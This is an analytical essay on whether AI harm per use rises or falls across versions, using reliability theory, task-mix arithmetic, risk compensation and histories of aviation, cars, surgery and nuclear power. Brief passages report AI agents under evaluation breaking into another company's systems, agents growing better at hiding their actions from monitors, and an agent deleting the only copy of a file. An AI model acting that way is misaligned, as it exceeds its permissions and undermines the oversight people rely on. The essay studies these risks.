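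When programmers patch conventional code, they usually change a few lines and can look up which other parts of the program use them. How a neural network responds to a school bus depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, many of which also affect other behaviors. Retraining adjusts the weights until the network does better on the new examples. This can also change how it handles inputs unrelated to the original problem, and developers can't tell which ones by inspecting the weights.

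Retraining can also fail to fix the fault. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the difficulty comes from end-to-end learning, in which a network learns the whole task, instead of engineers building the system from separate parts. This makes sophisticated behavior easier to obtain but may make faulty behavior hard to remove.

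When developers build a new version, they keep their training data, the tests they wrote after earlier failures, the filters and permission checks around the model, and their own experience. If they adjust the old network instead of training one from scratch, much of its behavior usually carries over too. But the old version's safety record is harder to apply to the new one, even when everyone expects the new one to be better.

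Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much such a record is worth. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails with probability p each time someone calls on it, and is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse. Without any other evidence, the worst expected failure probability for the new system is

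$$1 - c\,(1 - p)$$

If the old system fails once in 10,000 times and the assessor is 99% confident, the formula gives the new system a failure rate of about one in 100. The figure is so high because the new system could fail every time if the assessor is wrong. A few tests would rule that out, so the formula is mainly a warning against releasing a replacement based on its predecessor's record alone.

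Littlewood and colleagues also found that it isn't safe to reuse the old system's odds for the new one, even if the new one is certain to be no worse. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail every time, so one success would prove it perfect. Suppose the new system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time. It is certainly no worse, but the improvement has made a flaw easier for tests to miss, so after one success there is still a one in three chance that the new system is flawed.

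Over several versions, the failure rate may fall while each version is in use and jump when the next one arrives. Bishop and Bloomfield thought such jumps would matter little in the long run. Their limit on what one fault can add to the failure rate, 1/(e·t), also applies to a fault introduced by a repair or an upgrade, if t counts only the use since that change. But if developers soon replace each version, the limit has little time to fall before the next jump. If every version replaces the old faults with 100 new ones and drives 100 million miles, the bound on the total failure rate at the end of each version's life is 0.37 failures per million miles, however many versions came before. That bound falls from one version to the next only if later versions introduce fewer new faults or are used more before they are replaced.

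### What testing before release can establish

A developer could avoid the jump by testing each version until its failure rate is known to be low, unless the required rate is extremely low. Littlewood and Strigini showed why testing does not work in that case. Their main example was the rule that critical systems on airliners should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

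Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and nobody has other grounds for trusting it. Littlewood and Strigini calculated the probability that it will run for another t hours without a failure as

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. A 50% chance of another billion clean hours requires first observing a billion, or about 114,000 years.

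Butler and Finelli (1991), two NASA researchers, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* how long it would take to see one failure of a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would have to run for more than a million years, and 10,000 copies would need 114 years. They then used Nagel and Skrivan's data on six programs to test whether a reliability growth model could shorten the wait. In one program, the first two repairs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to about 0.26%, and the next three lowered it only to 0.08%. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and estimated that the program would need about 17 repairs to become reliable enough for an aircraft. Finding the last fault would take 42 years, even for a slow program tested at 1,000 times its normal speed. Across the six programs, the estimates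 ranged from 19 to 66 years.

Both papers are about what testing can prove, and a system may be safer than anyone can show. Littlewood and Strigini mention Bell's telephone switches, which contained complex software and reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People learned how reliable the switches were only after many copies had been in use for years.

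Most AI products don't need to be as reliable as flight controls, and a large fleet gathers experience quickly, but the problem returns if the system changes faster than evidence accumulates. Human drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars take about six months to drive that far. If the company changes the driving software every month, no single version will cover that distance. An analyst who combines the versions' records must assume that the versions are similar enough in the ways that affect safety.

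### Koopman's argument about growing fleets

Phil Koopman argues that rare faults become a bigger problem as a fleet grows. He says a company with 10 robotaxis can declare success if they drive down the road without hitting things. At 100 cars, it has to deal with clogged streets, unsafe places to let passengers out, and wet concrete. At 1,000, it regularly meets new situations that a person would muddle through, and at a million, even one-in-a-million situations are unavoidable. These thresholds are only illustrative, but the arithmetic behind them is sound. If a situation arises once in 100 million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 10 cars will meet it about once in 200 years, 1,000 cars about once in two years, and a million cars about 500 times a year.

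A larger fleet also finds rare faults sooner, which should help its developers lower the harm rate per mile. Whether it helps enough depends on how many rare faults there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates this with two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. The first car can meet 100 different surprises, each arising once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its developers have seen each surprise about 10 times and, with luck, fixed them all. The second can meet 100,000 surprises, each arising once in 100 billion miles. After the same billion miles, its developers have seen only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

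The two cars have the same failure rate at the start, so early crash data can't distinguish them. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound doesn't help with the second car either, because it does not drop below the starting rate until about 37 billion miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would take more than 170 years to cover that distance, and a fleet 100 times larger would take less than two years.

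Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a real-world distribution like the second car's could keep the simple method of driving, failing and fixing from working. More recently he has written that the world is always changing and that, for practical purposes, the number of unusual situations is infinite. That would supply the endless faults a permanent plateau requires. But he doesn't measure how many unusual situations there are, and the case for a ceiling depends heavily on that number.

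A large fleet can also fail in ways that a small one can't. Robotaxi companies have remote staff who help when a car can't handle a situation, so the software does not need to have learned every situation. Koopman considers such help essential, but points out that the car must detect when it needs help, and machine learning systems often fail to do this because they are overconfident. A power outage could also leave more cars needing help at once than the staff could handle. Harm per mile could then rise with fleet size even if the software had not changed.

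### How developers can limit the reset

Developers can usually release a new version in stages, starting with a small share of users or vehicles and expanding if nothing goes wrong. Regression tests check that the new version handles situations that earlier versions handled correctly or that developers have since fixed. If the new version still causes trouble in use, developers can roll back to the old one. Pan and colleagues recommend testing again and comparing failures before and after each change, even when an AI system makes the changes to itself.

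Suppose a company whose cars drive 4 million miles a week installs a new version on 1% of them. A fault that causes a failure every 10,000 miles will appear about four times in the first week, instead of the 400 times it would if the whole fleet had the new version. The company can then withdraw the version, so the fleet's failure rate rises only slightly and briefly. A fault that causes a failure every 10 million miles would take almost five years to show up in the same trial, so it will probably reach the whole fleet and cause a failure about every two and a half weeks. If the two faults cause equally serious failures, the second does a thousandth as much damage per mile as the first.

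Rare faults may not be safe to ignore, and Adams's figures can't show that they are, because they measure how often faults appear and not how much harm they do. A fault that causes $1,000 of damage once in a million miles costs $1,000 per million miles. One that causes $10 million of damage once in 100 million miles is 100 times rarer but costs $100,000 per million miles. A staged release is also least likely to catch a rare fault like this.

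These precautions keep the reset small when a new version's serious faults are common enough to appear in the trial and the company notices them quickly. They work less well when the harm is slow to appear, as with bad medical advice, or can't be undone, as when an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file. Rolling back the software can prevent more deletions, but it won't restore the file. The developers must also be willing to wait, because a week-long trial can find only the faults that appear in a week of limited use. If another version is due the following month, much of what they learn about this one will soon be out of date.

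## The case that harm rates will rise

The average use of AI could become more harmful even if developers fix more faults than they introduce. People give harder and more important jobs to a system that has worked well for them, so the average job becomes riskier each year. A chatbot that gets a date wrong may waste a minute of someone's time, but an AI agent that makes the same mistake while paying a company's bills can lose the company money.

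Few people forecast that harm per use will rise, but several groups have argued for parts of that view. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems had generally become more reliable over the previous year and that companies were using them far more as a result. They also warned that an agent's failures can do more harm than a chatbot's because people have fewer chances to step in.

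Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, conclude that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy. They rank systems on five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the agent writes and runs its own code. They oppose building agents at the highest level and prefer ones over which people keep some control. They base their argument on a review of products and research, not on measured failure rates, and they acknowledge that autonomy also brings benefits.

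In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) expect more incidents, and more severe ones, because AI is becoming more capable, autonomous and widely used. Their forecast of severity is more relevant to harm per use, since wider use alone could raise the number of incidents.

The most recent warning came in September 2026 from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

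### How the average can rise while every task gets safer

Suppose we sort uses of AI into types of task. Then

$$\text{average harm per use} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i\,s_i$$

where wᵢ is the share of uses that belong to type i, pᵢ is the probability that such a use ends in failure, and sᵢ is the average severity of the failure. Repairs lower p. Users decide w, and s depends largely on what they allow the system to do.

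Take a system with only two types of task, and suppose for now that all failures are equally severe. Developers halve the failure rate on both types, while users bring the system many more hard tasks:

| | Share before | Failure rate before | Share after | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90% | 1% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Hard tasks | 10% | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| All tasks | 100% | 1.9% | 100% | 3.2% |

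Before the change, easy tasks contribute 0.9 failures per 100 uses and hard tasks contribute 1.0; afterwards, they contribute 0.2 and 3.0. The average failure rate rises by two-thirds even though the system fails half as often on both kinds of task. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If a failure on a hard task does ten times as much damage as one on an easy task, average harm per use nearly triples.

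If failures on easy and hard tasks are equally severe, the average harm rate rises only when hard tasks exceed about 31% of use. If exposure is instead measured in hours of human work replaced, the failure rate falls when a hard task replaces four times as much work as an easy one.

A shift between two fixed types of task can't raise the average forever. Once every task is hard, the average is the failure rate on hard tasks, and further repairs bring it down. If developers halved the rates again, to 0.25% and 2.5%, no mix of tasks could keep the average at 3.2%. For the rise to last, people must keep finding new tasks that are harder, or on which failure does more harm.

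Harm per use may rise while overall harm falls. If people fail at hard tasks 8% of the time and a system fails at them 5% of the time, giving those tasks to the system prevents failures, even though it raises the system's average failure rate.

### Harder and more consequential work

Longer tasks give a system more opportunities to go wrong. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and any error ruins the task, it fails at about 10% of ten-step tasks. If developers halve the error rate and users respond by assigning 50-step tasks, it fails at about 22% of them. These figures exaggerate the effect because real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, but Bengio and colleagues report that failure rates do increase with task length.

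Some evidence suggests that people are assigning AI longer tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, including its programming agent, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches for which Claude Code worked without stopping nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase continued smoothly between model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have been growing more ambitious or more trusting.

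Most of this work was not very dangerous. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for outside developers, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. The company expects riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common as agents spread into other industries. That would raise the severity term in the formula even if failure rates held steady.

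### Less supervision

An agent's failure often does harm only if nobody catches it in time. Suppose a system fails on 10% of tasks and its user catches 80% of the failures, so 2% of tasks end badly. If the failure rate falls to 5%, but the user now trusts the system and catches only 40% of failures, 3% of tasks end badly.

Economists and psychologists use the term risk compensation for this kind of response, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in a 1975 study of the safety standards the US government imposed on new cars in the 1960s. He used earlier data to predict how many people would have died on the roads without the standards, and found that about as many died with them. He also found some evidence that the standards had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths, which he attributed to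 riskier driving.

Critics objected that his prediction depended heavily on his choice of years and variables, and later evidence is mixed. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater seat belt use in US states had reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant increase in deaths among people outside them. But in a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with antilock brakes crashed about as often as taxis without them, and observers found that drivers with the new brakes took sharper turns and kept to their lanes less well.

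One plausible explanation is that drivers feel the benefit of better brakes every day but rarely notice what a seat belt does. AI is more like the brakes, since users see how well it works each time it completes a task. But even Peltzman argued only that riskier driving had canceled the safety benefit. Reduced supervision alone would raise the harm rate only if people overcompensated.

Records of how people supervise AI are also mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they had stopped approving each step and were watching for trouble instead. This may be a sensible way to supervise, but the figures don't measure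 what share of the agent's mistakes each group caught.

People may also have less time to check what AI produces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded partly by building tools to monitor the agents, so supervision need not fall as much as reading does.

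People who review an agent's work also do not always exercise independent judgment. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favor, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The analysts were not necessarily making mistakes, since such decisions can have more than one reasonable answer, but the result gives reason to doubt that they would have overruled bad advice. Bengio and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they already had a favorable attitude to AI.

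Supervisors can lose skill, too. In a clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumors without AI after several months of working with it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that agents are becoming harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do, so supervisors could catch fewer failures even if they stay just as vigilant. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations, reports that the potential for AI to undermine users' judgment appears to be increasing.

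### Abilities that serve people who intend harm

People can misuse a system that works correctly, so harm from misuse can grow as the system improves. A model that writes more persuasive letters or completes longer programming tasks is more useful to both honest customers and criminals, unless its safeguards can distinguish between them. If one use in 10,000 is malicious, and better models raise the success rate of those uses from 20% to 60%, harm from misuse triples without any new fault in the software.

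Even a tiny share of malicious uses can matter, because one success can do enormous damage. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million financial scam that general-purpose AI helped to carry out. If misuse on that scale occurred once in a billion uses, it would add about 2.6 cents of harm to the average use. Better safeguards could make successes rarer, and defenders can use the same abilities, so whether misuse raises the harm rate depends on whether attackers or defenders improve faster.

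### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some accidents come from the way a system's parts interact, so fixing the parts one at a time won't prevent them. He developed the argument partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a control-room light led operators to think it had closed. Misled about the state of the reactor, they cut back the emergency cooling water.

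Perrow blamed a combination of two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily understand. It is tightly coupled if one event leads to the next so quickly or so rigidly that nobody can intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident. He called such accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent.

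A company might use one AI agent to read customers' emails and update their accounts, and a second to issue refunds based on those accounts. If the first misreads an unusual email, the second could follow its instructions correctly and still pay thousands of people who are owed nothing. Testing each agent separately might not reveal this danger. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of agents, since 10 agents form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. Bengio and colleagues note that errors can spread between agents, and that agents built on the same model may fail together, but they found little evidence of such failures in deployed systems.

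Several authors have applied Perrow's theory to AI. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that more complex AI components with broader roles make a system harder for its operators to understand, which leads to more normal accidents. It also argues that managers can loosen coupling by decentralizing, but that this adds complexity. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarizes a 2018 argument by Matthijs Maas that the speed at which AI systems interact and the competitive pressure on their developers are further dangers. Wei and Heim infer that severe incidents from general-purpose AI are inevitable over time.

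But even a small, constant risk per task makes a disaster almost certain after enough tasks, so accidents can be inevitable without the accident rate rising. Perrow's theory supports a rise only if AI systems become more complex or tightly coupled faster than people learn to manage them. The theory is hard to test because, as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins has pointed out, Perrow gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling.

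The main reply comes from research on high-reliability organizations. In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power, which all seemed complex and tightly coupled. They found organizations that had very few serious accidents for the amount of dangerous work they did. They credited constant training, overlapping checks, and a willingness to let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. On a carrier, for example, even a junior member of the deck crew can stop a landing.

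Perrow did not regard every catastrophe as a normal accident. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he blamed some on serious management failures that the technology did not make inevitable. But in 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US military's handling of nuclear weapons and found a history of close calls behind what had looked like an excellent safety record.

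AI companies can copy some of the practices of reliable organizations. Wei and Heim praise the US system for reporting aviation safety problems. It works partly because NASA, which runs it, doesn't regulate airlines and can keep reporters anonymous, so people are more willing to report. But the organizations that the Berkeley group studied used equipment that they understood well and that changed slowly, unlike a new AI model. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, warned that practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

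### Delegation is a choice

Users can wait until AI is more reliable before giving it harder work. In the example above, a company's average failure rate would not rise if it waited until failures on hard tasks fell from 10% to about 2.8% before letting those tasks reach 60% of use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers relax approval requirements only after an agent has proved reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

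Some people already seem to behave this way. Anthropic concluded that users give its models less autonomy than the models could handle, and estimated that 80% of agents' actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Anthropic's own staff did start supervising Claude Code less, but it had also improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

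Harm rates may rise even if companies are sensibly cautious about which tasks they give AI. Suppose they hand over each type of task as soon as AI fails at it no more than 5% of the time. Each new type then starts with a higher failure rate than the older types, which have since improved, so adding it raises the average. The average stays below 5% but can still rise toward it. To limit harm, companies would also have to require lower failure rates for tasks where failures are more severe.

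People who decide what to delegate to AI may not be strict enough if others bear the losses, and a cautious company may lose business to a less cautious one before the difference in their safety records becomes clear. The argument that people will limit delegation to prevent harm is therefore strongest where those making the decision can measure the failure rate and will bear the losses themselves.

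### Observations that would distinguish this view

If a changing mix of tasks is driving harm upward, failure rates should fall within each type of task while average harm per use rises. An analyst can check this by applying the new failure rates to the old mix of tasks. In the two-task example, this gives 0.95%, half the original 1.9%, although the actual average has risen to 3.2%. Those who expect systems to improve steadily in use would predict that both the fixed-mix average and the actual average fall. Those who expect each version to bring new faults would predict that the average sometimes rises even with the mix held constant.

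The timing of harm should also depend on its cause. New faults should cause trouble soon after an update. Greater delegation should raise harm when users grant wider permissions or stop checking, even if the software hasn't changed, and misuse should rise when criminals learn what an existing model can do. If normal accidents are becoming more common, investigators should find more cases where every part worked as designed. To look for these patterns, analysts would need records of the task, the permissions and the amount of supervision as well as the failure.

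## Did harm rates fall for earlier technologies?

Cars and airliners kill far fewer people per mile or per flight than they once did. People who expect AI to become safer often cite them as precedents, because chatbots and robotaxis have been in wide use for only a few years. But death rates for cars and airliners also rose at times, sometimes for years, and much of the overall improvement had little to do with repairing the machines.

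### Commercial aviation

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated an airline passenger's risk of dying each time they board a flight. Their figures, which MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports, cover the whole world and include deliberate attacks as well as accidents:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
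| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell 39-fold, or about 7% a year. Barnett said that one might expect risk to reach some irreducible level, but there is no sign of one in the figures after half a century. This counts against the view that harm rates must soon level off.

The rate of fatal jet accidents also fell steeply with experience. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2003) lists 509 fatal accidents in 412 million departures from 1959 to 2002. The 2026 edition lists 645 in 998 million departures through 2025, so the latest 586 million departures added only 136 fatal accidents. In Crow's power law, these totals give a growth exponent β of about 0.27, a faster improvement than the 0.47 of Littlewood and Strigini's command and control system. The estimate is rough because it uses only two points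 and Boeing revised its records between the two editions.

Aviation's total harm has fallen too, at least when measured in accidents. Between the two most recent decades, the fatal accident rate dropped by 60% while departures rose by 22%, so the number of fatal accidents fell by about half.

Deaths vary more from year to year than accidents do. In industry figures published by Avionews, the accident rate fell from 1.42 per million flights in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. The totals also depend on which crashes are counted. The manufacturers' statistics for 2025 exclude the June crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified it.

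New designs contributed to the long decline. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average of fatal accidents per million flights for each. The latest averages are 2.45 for the first generation, 1.11 for the second, 0.14 for the third and 0.04 for the fourth. The first two averages end around 1981 and 2008, when few of those jets were still flying, so part of the difference is due to the era rather than the aircraft. The last two both end in 2025, which makes them fairer to compare, but Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison because its own jets make 79% of fourth-generation flights.

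Some of these gains have a plausible engineering explanation. Third-generation jets have navigation displays and systems that warn of nearby terrain, and they fly into the ground 87% less often than second-generation jets. Fourth-generation jets have computers that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, and their rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower than that of third-generation jets. Designers made these accidents rarer by building a different aircraft, which is closer to releasing a new AI model than to patching an old one.

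It is harder to tell whether each aircraft type also became safer with age. Airbus begins each generation's curve in its tenth year of service, which leaves out the early years. Boeing used to chart accident rates by years since introduction, but it dropped the chart from its 2007 edition as misleading because many other factors had shaped the curves.

Boeing's figures for 1993 to 2002 suggest what some of those factors were. First-generation jets such as the 707 and DC-8 had 27.4 accidents of all kinds per million departures, compared with 1.5 for the newest generation. The older designs had been in service for more than 30 years, so experience with a design was not enough to make it one of the safest. The airlines still flying them were often small ones, which meant the jets were operating in new conditions. The four first-generation jets on Boeing's list of accidents in 2002 belonged to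 Fine Air, Hewa Bora Airways, New Gomair and Arrow Air.

Newer jets weren't always safer, either. In the same decade, early wide-body jets, such as the first 747s and the DC-10, had 5.2 accidents per million departures, while the older second-generation jets had 2.9.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 has been in service since 1968, and Boeing has redesigned it three times. Boeing gives separate rates for crashes that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone on board:

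| Version | First service | Fatal hull losses through 2025 | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100/-200 | 1968 | 51 | 0.87 |
| 737-300/-400/-500 | 1984 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 1998 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 2017 | 2 | 0.27 |

The first two redesigns each cut the rate by about 70%. The third more than tripled it.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines to save fuel and mounted them farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, engineers added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. When that sensor gave a false reading, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October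 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

MCAS was a regression in the strict sense, a new fault introduced by an update. Earlier 737s did not have the system, so their decades of safe flying gave no information about it. The sensor failures were ordinary, but MCAS changed what a sensor failure could do to the aircraft.

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. It told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first, before the software fix was ready. Regulators then grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and so that pilots could always override it.

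The MAX had two fatal crashes in fewer than a million flights before it was grounded, a rate of more than two per million, comparable to that of the first jets. If it had been as safe as its predecessor, the chance of two such crashes in a million flights would have been about 0.3%. Boeing's figures imply that the MAX had made about 7.4 million flights by the end of 2025, more than six million of them since it returned to service, with no further fatal hull loss. The crash rate has fallen, but even at the older plane's rate we would expect only about half a crash in that many flights, so the MAX could still be several times as dangerous as its predecessor. Fatal crash counts also leave out faults that kill nobody, such as the one in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts.

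Airbus put new engines on its A320 family at about the same time. Fatal hull losses fell from 0.07 to 0.04 per million departures, so redesigning a mature product doesn't have to make it less safe. But it can, even when the company has half a century of experience with the product and a regulator reviews the changes.

### American roads

The longest series is for American road deaths. *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), gives deaths and mileage for every year:

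| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.1 | 36 | 36.0 |
| 1904 | 0.75 | 172 | 22.9 |
| 1909 | 2.6 | 1,174 | 45.3 |
| 1921 | 55 | 13,253 | 24.1 |
| 1961 | 737 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 3,026 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2019 | 3,262 | 36,355 | 1.11 |
| 2021 | 3,132 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
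| 2024 | 3,294 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The US road death rate fell by 95% from 1921 to 2024, while cumulative mileage grew roughly 490-fold, which gives a growth exponent of about 0.5. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 for the first half of 2025.

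Between 1921 and 1972, the death rate per mile driven fell by 82%, but mileage grew 23-fold. As a result, the number of deaths each year more than quadrupled, rising by more than 42,000.

The rate also rose in several periods. It almost doubled from 1904 to 1909, and from 1907 to 1913 it was higher than in 1900. Cars were becoming faster and reaching less experienced drivers, which may explain the rise, but the early figures are uncertain. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* describes 1923 as the first year for which anyone estimated mileage, so the earlier mileages must be reconstructions. Some states also did not yet report deaths reliably.

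The rise from 1961 to 1966 was smaller, at 12%, but it helped bring about the first federal safety standards for cars. The latest rise began in 2020. Americans drove 11% fewer miles that year than in 2019, yet 7% more of them died on the roads, and by 2021 the death rate was 24% higher than in 2019. Smart Cities Dive (2026) links the increase to the start of the pandemic and cites research on speeding, distraction and aggressive driving. The rate did not return to its 2019 level until 2025. A mature technology had become more dangerous for several years, mainly because people used it differently.

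Whether a harm rate fell can depend on the denominator. PBS notes that road deaths per mile fell by more than 90% between 1921 and 1997, but deaths per person were almost the same in both years. People drove many more miles in 1997, which offset the lower risk per mile.

Federal health officials reported in 2011 that the US death rate from overdoses of prescription opioid painkillers had nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2008, and that sales had quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. Deaths per resident rose sharply, while deaths per dose sold changed much less. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, one of the best-selling brands, made its tablets harder to crush and inject. Later research found that heroin deaths rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. The new tablets reduced one kind of misuse, but some of the harm moved to a product the company did not sell.

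### New rockets and new operations

Rockets fit the first-day claim better than cars do. The Space Review counted 29 first flights of new rockets between January 1980 and March 2002, of which 14 failed. That 48% failure rate was about eight times the rate for all launches. Second flights have historically been about as risky as first flights, so improvement does not start immediately. The Aerospace Corporation, a US research center for space programs, considers growing experience with a rocket family one of the most significant influences on launch success.

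*Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* explains that a new rocket's early flights fail far more often than engineers' risk models predict, because the models usually describe a mature rocket, from which testing and flight have already removed many faults.

Surgeons also improve with practice. In the late 1980s they began to remove gallbladders through small incisions, using a camera, instead of opening the abdomen. *Complications After Laparoscopic and Conventional Cholecystectomy* reports that at one hospital, complications followed 13.3% of the first 30 keyhole operations, 7.5% of the next 40 and 2% of the next 730. The first two rates reflect only about four and three patients with complications. The hospital also restricted the new operation to a small group of experienced surgeons, so the 2% is not due to practice alone.

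Keyhole surgery initially made one serious injury more common across the profession. Surgeons had damaged the main bile duct in fewer than 0.2% of gallbladder operations before the change, but in 0.5% to 1.5% in the early 1990s, according to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*. The camera gave a flat picture from an unfamiliar angle, and surgeons could no longer feel the tissue, so they sometimes cut the wrong duct. Most had learned the operation in a course of one to three days. Infected and slow-healing wounds, the most common complications of the older operation, became rarer and milder. A single complication rate would have hidden that frequent, minor harm fell while rare, severe harm rose.

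Surgeons then had to learn again with robots. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* compared 15,145 robotic gallbladder operations with 622,620 ordinary keyhole ones between 2010 and 2019. Surgeons would need to perform 300 to 450 robotic operations before their rate of bile duct injury matched the rate for ordinary keyhole surgery, but 87% of them had performed fewer than 10.

AI has an advantage here because an update can correct every copy of a program at once, but each user still has to learn individually. An accountant who starts to supervise an AI agent is in roughly the position of a surgeon back from a three-day course, however much experience the agent's developer has.

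### Nuclear power

Accidents at nuclear plants became rarer, but the worst ones account for most of the total damage. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimated the cost of 174 accidents since 1946. Accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent per plant from the 1950s on, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl in 1986. The rate then leveled off at 0.002 to 0.003 a year per plant, or about one accident a year worldwide.

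The raw count of incidents, however, rose at first because the industry was growing. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), which uses an earlier dataset, gives an average of 0.55 incidents a year while the industry was small, 3.6 a year between the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and Chernobyl, and slightly more than two a year after Chernobyl.

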